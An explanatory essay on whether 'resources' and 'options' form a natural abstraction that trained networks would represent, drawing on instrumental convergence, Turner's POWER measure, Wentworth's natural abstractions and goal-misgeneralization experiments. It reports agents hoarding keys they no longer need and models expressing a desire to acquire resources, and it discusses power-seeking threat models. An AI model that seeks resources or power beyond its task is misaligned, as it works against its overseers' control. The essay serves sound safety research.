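# Are "resources" and "options" natural abstractions that a trained network would represent?

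## What is disputed, and the terms needed to follow it

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as money, tools, access and freedom of movement, because these help with almost any goal. Some AI safety researchers also expect that a system trained on many tasks will come to want resources for their own sake, and will keep gathering them when no task calls for it. This assumes that a trained neural network has one internal quantity representing resources in general, to which a learned preference could attach. Sceptics answer that "resource" is a label people give to things that look nothing alike to a network, so a network may learn many separate quantities, each with its own value. The dispute is part of a broader one about natural abstractions, which are summaries of the world that a wide variety of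 learners should converge on. John Wentworth and David Lorell have formalised this idea as natural latents.

### One agent and four forms of resource

The disagreement is easier to see with a hypothetical agent that delivers parcels in a simulated building. At every step, its network receives a picture of the screen, a short list of numbers, text from the building's computer and a map of the nearby floor. Resources appear in these inputs in four forms.

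| Form of resource | What reaches the network | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | The number 14 in one slot of a list | Paying for a lift ride or a fresh battery |
| A key | A patch of yellow pixels in the corner of the picture | Opening the storeroom |
| Permission to edit the delivery schedule | The letters "rw" where "r" would otherwise stand, in a line of text | Changing the order of deliveries |
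| Room to move | A block of zeros around the agent, in a grid where ones are walls | Leaving in any direction |

The rows are alike only in the right-hand column. In the middle column, more coins means a higher number, more room means a different pattern of zeros, and having the permission differs from lacking it by a single character. A resource is anything an agent can hold or have access to that lets it reach outcomes it otherwise could not. Open floor counts even though the agent does not hold it, because the agent has access to it and would lose outcomes without it. An option is an outcome the agent can still reach from its current situation, so picking up the key adds every delivery behind the storeroom door to its options. In reinforcement learning, "option" also has a separate technical meaning, a packaged course of action.

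### How training makes a means valuable

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. The part of the network that picks actions is the policy: it takes in the inputs and puts out a probability for each action. The agent acts and sometimes earns a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions which turned out better than expected become more likely. Many methods get the expectation from a value function, a learned estimate of the total future reward to be had from a situation. In symbols,

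V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E marks an average over what may happen from situation s onwards, rₜ is the reward t steps later, and γ, a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, describes value functions as predictions of long-term usefulness and puts the confusion of reward with value first on a list of practical pitfalls.

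The parcel agent shows how the two can differ. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 for everything else, γ is 0.9, and the delivery point is behind the storeroom door. With the door open, one more step completes the delivery, so that situation has a value of 1. Standing at the closed door with the key has a value of 0.9. Early in training, the agent picks up the key only half the time and fails whenever it doesn't, so the situation before picking up the key has a value of about 0.4 (half of 0.81). Picking up the key leads to a situation whose value, discounted by one step, is 0.81. The algorithm computes a gain of about 0.4 and makes picking up the key more likely, even though that action has never produced a reward itself.

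An agent's value function can rate one thing highly while its policy steers toward another. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. The value function came to rate positions at the wall highest, but the policy just moved right. When the experimenters made the wall passable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. "What the agent values" can therefore mean either an estimate inside the network or whatever drives its behaviour, and the worry about hoarded resources concerns the second.

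Between the inputs and the outputs lie features, quantities that the network computes internally and that later computation can use. In the simplest case the value estimate is a weighted sum of them,

V(s) ≈ w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₙfₙ(s),

and no choice of weights can bring back information that the features leave out. A local feature responds to one form of resource only. A shared feature is a single feature that responds to several forms because of what they make possible.

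The same episode changes the agent's estimates differently depending on whether a feature is local or shared. Suppose an episode with a key goes 0.4 better than estimated, and the algorithm moves the weight of each active feature by a tenth of the error. If the active feature is local to keys, its weight rises by 0.04, and the estimate for a situation with the edit permission and no key doesn't change. If the feature is shared, and the permission activates it as strongly as the key did, that estimate also rises by 0.04, even if the agent has never used a permission. This example holds the features fixed, but in a real network training also changes them, and determines whether a shared feature exists at all.

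### Means that turn into ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call a goal terminal when it is an end in itself and instrumental when it is a means to one. They study what happens when a reward function, either written by people or inferred by an algorithm from people's choices, confuses the two. Up to scale and a constant, the mistaken reward is (1 − β)r + βV\*, where r is the true reward, V\* is the value function of the best policy, and β, above 0 and at most 1, is the degree of confusion. Even slight confusion can produce a policy that does very badly under the true reward. In their example, an agent waits a long time in a neutral state, passes through an instrumental state with a reward of −1, and reaches a terminal state with a large reward M before it returns to waiting. If the mistaken reward is as little as M/20 for each step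 in the instrumental state, and the wait is long enough, the best policy under that reward is to stay in the instrumental state forever, at a true reward of −1 per step.

In that case the fault lies in the reward, but agents can make the same mistake when the reward is correct. The standard example is Keys and Chests, another of the games that Langosco and colleagues used. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key in sight was a good policy. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

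Little in training had discouraged this behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same kind of maze and notes that most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests hardly distinguish an agent that pursues only chests from one that also pursues keys, whereas most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests do. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar case with shields. The agent gained reward from apples, lost it when monsters hit it, and never gained any from shields, but pursuing shields worked well in training because monsters were present. Training on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include periods with no monsters left, fixed the problem.

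Language models show a weaker version of this. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent picked up a useless key in 17% of its runs, though the task did not reward picking up keys. The paper conjectures that the model had learnt to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the tendency came from what the model had learnt before the task.

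Not everyone accepts that "instrumental" and "terminal" mark a real difference inside a network. Under Alex Turner's essay *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, a commenter argued that any capable agent ought to keep some savings and buy a little spare compute with no specific use in mind, as people buy insurance, and that every agent has to stop deliberating at some point and act. Turner replied, as another reader relayed it, that he meant circuits that simply seek power and aren't carrying out part of a wider plan. Buying spare compute can't show whether an agent values compute for itself, because the compute might always turn out to be useful. Surplus keys are a better test because the agent kept pursuing them after they stopped being useful, which is about as much as "valuing something for itself" can mean in a trained network.

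### The argument as a chain

With these terms, the case for expecting AI systems to want resources in general has four links.

1. Resources help in many tasks.
2. The network represents them as one thing.
3. Learned value attaches to that one thing.
4. The want carries over to new situations, including forms of resource that earned the agent nothing in training.

("Want" is shorthand for a tendency in behaviour and implies nothing about experience.)

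The claim about usefulness has had the most attention. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists resources and keeping one's options open among the goals that writers commonly propose as convergent, and suggests that many if not all such goals count as power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, the source of a formal measure called POWER, proves that in certain environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options available. In both works, theorists chose the grouping. A theorem about the best policy holds whatever mechanism produces that policy, so it would apply to a lookup table with no features as well as to a network.

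Money is the usual model for attachment and carry-over. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls the process by which a means becomes an end "intrinsification". People are not born wanting money, but having it so often coincides with getting what they want that acquiring it becomes rewarding even when they have nothing to buy. On this account, an AI agent whose successes regularly coincided with gains in power might come to seek "power more generally" and not just the specific forms of control that serve its goals. But in training, success always coincides with gains in specific forms of power, such as a particular key or permission. For the agent to come to value power in general, its network must already have a general representation of power for the value to attach to.

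Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, give good evidence that value attaches to features and carries over to new objects that have them. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in mazes seen as pixels, then offered each agent pairs of objects, many of them new to it. Using one score per object, they could predict the direction of about 90% of held-out choices. The agents favoured new objects that shared a feature with their training goal, with shape counting for more than colour, and these preferences persisted after further training on a different goal. A feature that already had value also hindered other features from gaining it, which would matter if a network learnt to recognise keys long before it learnt anything broader.

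However, the pixels show an object's shape and colour but not whether it "lets the agent reach more outcomes". An agent whose feature is "cross-shaped" will chase crosses. In Keys and Chests, the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory, which it already held, instead of using them on the unopened chests. That looks much more like valuing the appearance of a key than valuing what a key makes possible. This is one game with one form of resource, so it cannot show what a network would learn from four, but it does show why the link about representation, which is the subject here, cannot be taken for granted.

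### Stock, category and valued category

Discussions of the representation link often treat three claims as one. The weakest is that a network represents each particular stock, such as the number of coins. Researchers test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from the network's internal activity. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example of such a stock from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the number of target squares still empty. Successful probes for coins, keys, permissions and free floor would show that the network represents each of these four stocks, but not whether anything in the network connects them.

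To represent the category "resource", a network needs a feature that responds to coins, a useful key, the permission and open floor because of what they make possible. The value estimate is easy to mistake for this feature, because an accurate one rises with all four for the same reason. But it also rises when the agent is carrying nothing and is one step from the delivery point. A feature for resources would have to distinguish the means of getting reward from closeness to it.

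Claiming that an agent values resources or options as a category goes further than claiming that it represents or uses the category. An agent values the category if it tends to acquire more of it, in whatever form is available, when the task gives no reason to. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tests part of this distinction for a different hidden quantity. It uses a probe to find a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to the quantity, then edits the activity along that direction and checks whether the agent's preferred action changes more than it does after an equally large edit in a random direction. This second step is needed because a probe can detect a quantity that has no effect on the agent's actions. Even if the quantity does affect them, the agent may not seek to increase it. For example, an agent could use an estimate of how well equipped it is to choose between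 two routes, but never go out of its way to become better equipped.

### Three possible answers

A network might have one shared feature for all resources, a separate feature for each kind, or a few features that each cover several kinds. In the third case, the parcel agent could have one feature for whatever it spends, one for keys and permissions (both give it access it would otherwise be refused), and one for room to move.

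Suppose the agent hoards everything, and its developers train it to stop hoarding keys. If one shared feature carries the value, the agent should also hoard fewer coins and permissions. If the features are local, it should keep hoarding both, and the developers would have to find and correct each habit separately. With the intermediate grouping, the agent would ask for fewer permissions but keep hoarding coins.

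## The case that resources and options are one feature of the world

The argument for a shared feature is that resources affect what can happen later. If a few quantities in an environment determine most of what follows, a learner that has to predict or control later events would do better by tracking those quantities, whatever its task and however they appear on the screen.

### A few things matter at a distance

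John Wentworth gave the most direct version of this argument in a review of Alex Turner's work on power-seeking. He accepted Turner's measure of power, POWER, but thought the model behind it left out why agents would compete for power. Turner used Markov decision processes, which consist of a list of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Each state stands for the whole world, so a state in which the agent holds a key is just a different entry on the list from a state in which it doesn't. The model therefore can't represent the key as a part of the world that two agents might both want. Wentworth preferred a model made of variables that influence one another, and he wanted to know which variables agents would end up fighting over.

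He answered that an agent can control many variables near it, but only a few of them, or some summary of them, affect anything far away in space or time. Agents with quite different goals for what happens far away will therefore compete to control the same few variables.

His example is a real-time strategy game, in which players gather materials, build bases and fight. Given enough time, players can build, destroy or move any soldier or building, so the present arrangement has little bearing on the distant future of the game. But building or destroying anything uses resources, so the resource counts still matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player has 50 soldiers and 10 buildings, each with two coordinates and a health score, plus a stock of ore and a stock of gas, which makes 182 numbers in total. Half an hour later, most of the soldiers are dead and the rest have moved, so the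 180 numbers for soldiers and buildings were a poor guide to who is now winning. A lead of 2,000 ore was a much better guide, because the player could have turned it into any kind of army. A player who wants to conquer the map and a player who just wants to build a wall both need ore.

Write X for the nearby variables, Y for the far-away ones and f(X) for the summary. The claim is that, whatever the agent goes on to do,

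P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

so someone who knows the summary learns nothing more about Y from the rest of X. If a goal u depends only on Y, it follows that E[u(Y) | X] = E[u(Y) | f(X)]. Any two nearby situations with the same summary are then equally good for that goal, and for every other goal about far-away things. No goal appears in the definition of f, which is the sense in which resources could be a feature of the world and not just of somebody's interests. Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents are an attempt to pin down summaries of this kind.

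Turner agreed with most of this but added that an agent with faraway goals will care about the summary only if it cares about anything in X. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes won't care about either. He also pointed out that agents value the summary for what it predicts and not for itself. So the argument, if it works, explains why a representation of resources would be useful to a network, but not why a network would want resources for their own sake, which is a later step in the overall argument.

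The parcel agent's coins, key and edit permission fit the argument because they will still affect which deliveries it can make tomorrow, when the corridor tile it stood on today will no longer matter. Room to move fits less well, because the open floor around the agent changes with every step and usually has no effect a day later.

Wentworth's argument supports a small number of features, which can be more than one. It supports merging them where the environment lets an agent convert one form of resource into another. Suppose that players in the strategy game can swap two units of ore for one of gas, in either direction and without a fee. The long run then depends only on ore plus twice gas, so one feature is enough. Without such a market, 100 units of ore and 50 units of gas lead to different futures, so a learner has to track both amounts. Money covers many goods because people can exchange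 it for them, but the parcel agent can't buy permissions in its building.

### Money as a yardstick

Wentworth suggested that the same variables could fill a gap in coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent with inconsistent preferences will waste something it could have kept. In the usual example, an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. It pays a penny for each swap and ends up with the drink it started with, three pennies poorer. The argument works only if we assume there is something that agents can always use more of, even if no agent values it for its own sake. People who make the argument usually call it money, and a decision is incoherent if it spends more money than necessary for the same result.

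Wentworth's candidate for the role of money, in a world with no money built into it, was the handful of variables through which nearby events influence distant ones. An agent that throws away control over these variables gets worse at controlling almost anything far away, so an observer can call the waste a mistake without knowing the agent's goal. He hoped to derive utility from this fact about the world instead of assuming at the outset that agents want things.

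If this is right, training that penalises waste should push an agent toward a common scale. An agent that sells a key for two coins on one floor and buys an identical key for three on the next has lost a coin for nothing. To avoid every such loss, it must weigh coins against keys consistently. But the common scale could be the agent's estimate of total future reward, which isn't a feature for resources. It is also unclear how far training makes agents consistent. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility but is sceptical of the argument that optimisation will make them do so.

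### POWER puts a key and a bank balance on one scale

Turner's measure reaches a common scale by another route, through what an agent could achieve from where it stands. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* treats power as the ability to achieve goals in general. For a state s,

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V\*(s, R) − R(s)].

Here R is a reward function, which gives every state a reward, and E is an average over reward functions drawn at random. V\*(s, R) is the value of s under the best policy for R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The fraction in front rescales the total to an average per step. A reward of 1 at every later step would add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ), and the fraction is the inverse of that sum.

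In a small case, POWER depends only on the number of outcomes the agent can reach. Suppose the agent can reach any of n outcomes in one step and then stays there permanently, and each outcome's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The best policy goes to the outcome with the highest reward, the fraction cancels, and POWER is the expected value of the highest of n random numbers. All n numbers fall below x with probability xⁿ, so the expected highest is the integral of 1 − xⁿ from 0 to 1, which is n/(n + 1).

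| Reachable outcomes | POWER | Gain from the last outcome added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

Suppose an agent that can reach one outcome picks up a key to a room with two more. Its POWER rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If it instead gets a bank balance that pays for two more outcomes, its POWER rises by the same amount, because the formula depends only on what the agent can reach.

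But a network couldn't track POWER by assigning a fixed amount to each kind of object. The same key would raise the POWER of an agent that already has nine outcomes available only from 0.90 to 0.92. Delay also lowers POWER. If the bank takes three steps to release the money and the agent can only wait, its POWER with γ at 0.9 is about 0.68 instead of 0.75. A feature for POWER would have to respond to the agent's whole situation, including what the agent already has and how soon it can use its resources.

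POWER also covers freedom of movement, which Wentworth's argument handles badly. Edouard Harris and colleagues at Gladstone AI calculated POWER for agents on small grids. On a three-by-three grid, an agent has more POWER in the centre, where no cell is more than two steps away, than in a corner, where the farthest cell is four steps away. In a maze, a short-sighted agent has the most POWER at junctions and the least in dead ends, while a far-sighted agent's POWER is concentrated in a few cells near the middle.

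A reader of this work asked whether instrumental convergence would also lead to natural abstractions. If most agents benefit from being in the centre of a maze, they should learn to track their distance from it and ignore the colour of the floor. Harris agreed, and suspected a connection between POWER and how well a network's features generalise, but he presented this as something to investigate. His calculations found the best policies directly, without neural networks. Distance from the centre is also a local feature, which doesn't help an agent that comes across a coin.

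### Whether the scale is the same for everyone

POWER has a definite value only after someone chooses a distribution over reward functions, and the choice matters. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* includes a case with a very short-sighted agent (γ = 0.12) and rewards that tend to be high. For about 91% of the reward functions, the best route is the one with less POWER.

Tarsney asks how much one can say without making that choice. He says an agent gains power when it can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could before, and some others. He proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, and almost certain to if its possibilities expand in every direction. He suggests that money, energy and compute might expand them this way, though he concedes that it takes "quite a bit of idealization"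 to suppose that these help with any end. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

For those choices, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict, without further assumptions about goals, which of two an agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Position B lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that rates three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 expects 1 from A and 5/6 from B. An agent that rates one outcome at 1 and three at 0 expects 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B. Which position has more power therefore depends on what the agent wants. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence will be more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute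 power, which almost any goal would favour.

This is a problem for the claim that "amount of resources" is a natural abstraction. A network trained on a particular mix of tasks could well learn a single scale, because the mix supplies the missing information about goals. But a network trained on a different mix could learn a different scale, and a natural abstraction is supposed to be something that many different learners arrive at. The networks might still share the partial ranking, in which having the key and three coins is better than having only three coins.

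In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue them. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that the power-seeking theorems don't show that agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. He also objects that Turner's model leaves out training and how agents learn values, so a result about most possible reward functions is weak evidence about any particular agent.

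Most models represent being shut down as a single state that the agent can never leave, which is why so few reward functions favour it. In one example, Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. By the n/(n + 1) formula, nine ways of counting sheep have a POWER of 0.90, compared with 0.75 for three real jobs. Thorstad suspects that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them similarly. If so, the number of options an agent has depends on which differences between outcomes matter to it, which the environment alone doesn't determine.

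Wentworth's version handles this case better. Counting sheep affects nothing far away, so the differences between the nine states would not appear in the summary. Someone still has to decide which far-away variables to include, but splitting one outcome into nine would not change the summary.

### From best policies to trained networks

Even a perfect common scale would only describe environments and goals. POWER averages over goals that an agent doesn't have, while training adjusts a network to the rewards it receives. In a long exchange with Turner, Richard Ngo argued that the path of training matters more than the optimum and that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. Turner first replied that optimal behaviour is the simpler case and a sensible place to start. He later wrote that Ngo had been right, and that failing to listen had greatly reduced the impact of his own work.

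He still finds the theorems interesting when applied to an agent that plans with an internal utility function over its own concepts. But such an agent already has some way of dividing the world into outcomes, and the theorems take it as given. They might predict what the agent would do with a concept of resources, but they can't show that training would produce one.

The case needs an argument about learning, which Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) help to supply in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They suggest as a rule of thumb that, other things being equal, a network is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. Many real-world tasks require an agent to acquire resources, they write, which "could lead to the goal of acquiring resources being consistently reinforced". They add that resources also appear on lists of convergent instrumental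 goals, and that this is no coincidence, because what earns reward across many training tasks will tend to be useful after training for roughly the same reasons.

Ngo and colleagues count this as a spurious correlation, and they expect training on a wider range of tasks to remove many such correlations. Resources may be an exception. Suppose the parcel agent trains on ten tasks, where coins help in four, keys in three and permissions in three. Holding coins goes with reward in 40% of the tasks, but holding a useful resource of some kind goes with reward in all of them. If the developers add ten more tasks, each with its own useful object, the figure for coins falls to 20% and the figure for useful resources in general stays at 100%. On this argument, varied training weakens the agent's attachment to particular objects, while holding useful resources in general remains the best predictor of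 reward.

The correlation doesn't have to be perfect either, since a network might learn the goal along with narrow exceptions for cases where the correlation fails. Ngo and colleagues also appeal to simplicity. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions in English, also followed instructions in French, which suggests it had learnt some general representation of obedience. "Follow instructions" may be simpler for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English". Likewise, "gather resources" may be simpler than "gather coins, keys and permissions".

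But one general preference is simpler only for a network that already has a feature for resources. Without that feature, the list of three objects is the shorter description, because the network can read coins, keys and permissions more or less directly from its inputs. Three local preferences, each active only in the tasks where it helps, would also earn exactly as much reward in training as one general preference. The general preference would develop faster, since all ten tasks would strengthen it while only three or four would strengthen each local one, but this too requires the network to have the feature first. Ngo and colleagues consider a system that learns from a very large body of data before it trains on reward, so it might already have the feature when reward training begins. For a network that starts from nothing, their argument assumes that the feature would form and doesn't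 establish it.

Thorstad draws the opposite conclusion from variety in training. He expects that as systems become more capable and meet a broader range of environments, they will make fewer mistakes like hoarding keys. He notes that any current language model can explain why hoarding them would be foolish, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, produced such an explanation when he prompted it. This is weak evidence about behaviour, because the language-model agent that picked up a useless key could presumably have given the same explanation.

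Behaviour that suggests models seek resources is no more decisive. Ngo and colleagues cite a finding that larger language models, and models with more training on human feedback, express a greater desire to acquire resources. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses a benchmark of 76 tasks to measure how often models show this and other convergent behaviours, but cautions that a high score doesn't establish that a model has a corresponding internal goal. Researchers have to examine the model's internals to find out whether it does.

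A general estimate of options would clearly be useful in one kind of training. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* describes an agent that receives a series of tasks, with free time between them when it can go anywhere. It doesn't know its next task, so its best plan is to wait in the state from which it would do best on average. POWER is a rescaled version of this average, taken over an imagined mix of tasks instead of the actual one. One objection to POWER is that it averages over goals the agent doesn't have, but that doesn't apply here because the agent may be given any of those goals next. A value estimate also rises when the agent gets close to a reward, but this is less of a problem here because the agent can't know which reward to approach before the task arrives. By contrast, an agent that reads its task at the start can ignore every resource the task doesn't require.

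So a network that has to prepare for unknown tasks should learn to compute a number that rises with coins, keys, permissions and room to move. But it could do this by learning a separate value for each of them and adding those values up. A new kind of resource would then add nothing to the total until the network had learnt its value.

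## The case that only people group them together

Sceptics expect most networks to learn a separate value for each useful thing and never form a general concept of a resource. A person sees a coin, a key, a permission and an empty corridor as four resources after years of trading one useful thing for another, but a network placed in a building for the first time receives four unrelated patterns of input. The sceptics' arguments come from economics, philosophy of science and AI research, and a reply to one often doesn't answer the others.

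### Resources have a role in common, not a substance

In *World Resources and Industries* (1933), the economist Erich Zimmermann argued that the word "resource" refers to a function that something serves for people, not to the thing itself. Bradley (2007) explains in *Resourceship* that Zimmermann called the earth's raw material "neutral stuff", which becomes a resource only when people want something and know how to use the material to get it. Zimmermann admitted that this view would disconcert anyone who thought of resources as physical things, since it turned the concept into "an elusive vapor".

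Petroleum shows what he meant. The oil under Texas was useless until people had engines and the industry to go with them. It then became one of the most valuable things on earth, although the oil itself had not changed. Even the amount of a resource depends on what people can do. Bradley, in a shorter essay also called *Resourceship*, notes that the first worldwide estimate of proved oil reserves, made in 1944, was 51 billion barrels. By the time of the essay, the figure was 1.4 trillion, although producers had pumped about twenty times the original estimate since 1944. The ground held less oil than before, but companies had found more of it and learnt how to extract it.

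A thing can also stop being a resource when wants change or something better replaces it. Hill (1990), in *Resources, Resistances, and Economic Growth*, extends the theory to "resistances", things that get in people's way, and argues that a new technique can turn a resistance into a resource. German salt miners threw away potash salts as a nuisance until chemists showed that the salts made good fertiliser.

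The parcel agent's key changes status in the same way. In the morning, when deliveries are waiting behind the storeroom door, the key is useful. By the afternoon the agent has made those deliveries and the key is neutral, though its yellow pixels in the corner of the picture haven't changed. If someone props the door open, the key is useless even in the morning. A feature that responds only to how things look therefore can't be a feature for resources.

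However, networks can learn quantities that depend on several things at once. A network could multiply "has the key" by "deliveries left behind the door", giving a number that falls to zero in the afternoon. An accurate value estimate needs something like this anyway, because an agent that valued the key equally all day would expect too much reward every afternoon, and training would correct the error.

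This reply shows that a network can track a role, but the product in the example applies only to keys. For coins, the network would need another product, such as the number of coins held multiplied by the number of lift rides still to come. Both products closely follow Zimmermann's definition, but they have nothing in common inside the network.

His definition is also narrower than the idea of a resource as anything that lets an agent reach outcomes it otherwise could not. The afternoon key still lets the agent into an empty storeroom, so it is a resource in the wider sense, but not in Zimmermann's, because nobody wants anything from the room. The wider sense depends on what the agent can do, not what it wants, so it is the better candidate for a concept that many different learners would share. But reward training favors Zimmermann's version, because knowing about rooms the network will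 never need to enter doesn't help it predict reward.

### Jade and money

A learner groups things so that what it learns about some of them will apply to the rest. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this can work when the members of a group have nothing physical in common.

Jerry Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argued that a scientific law can cover things that physics would not group together, and his example was money. Gresham's law holds that bad money drives out good. If shops must accept worn silver coins at the same value as full-weight ones, people spend the worn coins and keep the others. Fodor supposed that some law like this is true. It would cover exchanges of wampum (strings of shell beads), dollar bills and signed cheques. A physical description of all of these would be a long list of unrelated items joined by "or", and it would be "an accident on a cosmic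 scale" if the list matched any category in physics. The law doesn't depend on such a match, because it concerns what people do with money.

Fodor counted a category as a real kind if it appears in scientific laws, and he didn't think every grouping qualifies. For example, many events consist of something being moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has a law about them.

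Jaegwon Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, argues that jade is two kinds under one name. "Jade" covers two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade, found them all green, and so regard "jade is green" as a well-supported law. They then check their records and discover that every piece was jadeite. They now have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but no evidence about nephrite. So "jade is green" is not a proper law, because each instance of a proper law should give some reason to expect the same of the next.

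He backs this up with a general argument. If evidence about one kind of thing always supported claims about any group containing it, claims would be far too easy to confirm. Suppose the parcel agent has found a thousand coins useful. Every coin is also a "coin or doorstop", so the same thousand cases would support "coins and doorstops are useful". The agent could then conclude that doorstops are useful without ever having seen one.

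One objection is that any category can be split up in this way. Emeralds are either African or non-African, yet green African emeralds are good evidence that other emeralds are green. Kim agrees, and says the difference is that emeralds from different continents are similar in the respects that matter. Joining things with an "or" makes a category a poor basis for generalizing only when those things are too unlike each other.

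Kim also argues, about pain, that having one of several properties that do a job is the same as having the first, or the second, or the third. Describing these properties by their job doesn't make them any more alike. By the same argument, coins, keys and permissions don't share a property just because each has some feature that lets the agent reach more outcomes. Kim's example is a rule that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. Even if this is well supported in humans, he sees no reason to expect it of Martians with different brains, since he thinks such rules hold because of how a brain is wired.

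Now suppose that the parcel agent has learnt about coins and keys and meets the edit permission for the first time. Whichever philosopher is right, it has no way to know that the letters "rw" are worth having until it has edited the schedule and seen the result. After that, if Fodor's picture fits resources, the agent can apply what it has learnt about useful things in general, for example that it should fetch them before setting out because going back wastes time. If Kim's picture fits, the agent has to learn this again for permissions, even if it has gone back for coins thousands of times.

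Resources are partly a grouping that people impose and partly a category with shared rules. Coins are useful because the lift takes coins, and write permission is useful because a program checks for the letter "w". These mechanisms are as separate as the structures of jadeite and nephrite, the two minerals people call jade, so studying one teaches us little about the other. But the advice to fetch things before setting out applies to any resource, because it depends on the order in which the agent needs things and not on what they are. Such general rules are few and not very informative.

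Kim's argument is also weaker against a learner that has seen every form in the group. He accepts that "jade is green" is true and would hold for any new piece of either mineral. A buyer who has seen plenty of both can use the word "jade" correctly. Similarly, a network trained on all four forms of resource could have a shared feature that works well for those four. The objection applies to a fifth form that was absent from training, and the worry about AI systems seeking resources in general is largely about such forms.

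The philosophical dispute remains open. In *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, Ruth Millikan partly agrees with Kim. She holds that if psychological states have only a function in common, the psychologies of humans, apes, Martians and robots must be different sciences. Rosenberg (2001) argues that different ways of performing the same biological function will eventually differ enough in their effects to prevent them from sharing any law. McClamrock's *Emergence Unscathed* rejects Kim's conclusion. Fodor also kept his view, and while defending it against Kim he asked the question that Loewer (2009) uses as a title, *Why is there anything except physics?*

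### Two goals on one board

Even if resources form a real kind, a learner may have no use for the concept. Alfred Harwood, in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that when two systems arrive at the same concepts, it is almost entirely because the systems are alike. He lists four things they need to share.

- **Senses.** A system with a black-and-white camera won't form a concept of blue.
- **Surroundings.** Someone who has never come across a laptop won't have a concept of one.
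- **Constraints.** A system with unlimited memory has no need to summarise anything.
- **Goals.** Honeybees understand a dance that gives the direction and distance of flowers, whereas people took years of study to work it out, and only because some of them wanted to.

He illustrates the last two with a simple game on a 6 by 6 board of black and white pixels. An agent sees the whole board, moves a cursor one pixel at a time, and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps, it gets a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. One program that plays perfectly has a separate rule for each pixel and colour, 72 rules in all. If training penalises long programs, the agent might instead learn four rules, one for each colour in each half. Only this shorter program uses the concepts "top half" and "bottom half".

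Harwood then imagines two systems that both have to keep their programs short. System A has the goal just described. System B gets a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the inner 4-by-4 square. He suspects that A would learn "top half" and "bottom half", while B would learn "rim" and "middle". He didn't train any networks to test this.

The concepts in this game are statistically independent. Of the 18 pixels in the top half, 8 are in the middle square and 10 are on the rim, and the same is true of the bottom half. Knowing which half a pixel is in therefore gives B no information about the colour its goal requires there. The board, the senses and the limits on program length are the same for both systems, so the difference in concepts comes entirely from their goals.

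In a reply under the essay, John Wentworth agreed that systems need mostly the same environment to converge, but he didn't think they need the same senses if they are capable enough. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. He also said that systems don't need similar goals or constraints, as long as those goals and constraints reward fairly general-purpose capabilities and the systems actually acquire them. A failure to converge across different goals, he said, would be one of the clearest ways to refute his hypothesis.

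Wentworth's reason is that a system without summaries has to simulate every detail to reason correctly, which takes an enormous amount of computing, while a system whose summaries don't match the world makes mistakes. He thinks that reasoning correctly with little computing requires the natural abstractions, and that these form a definite list for any environment. A fully general agent needs nearly all of them, while a narrow or weak agent typically uses only some, depending partly on its senses and goals.

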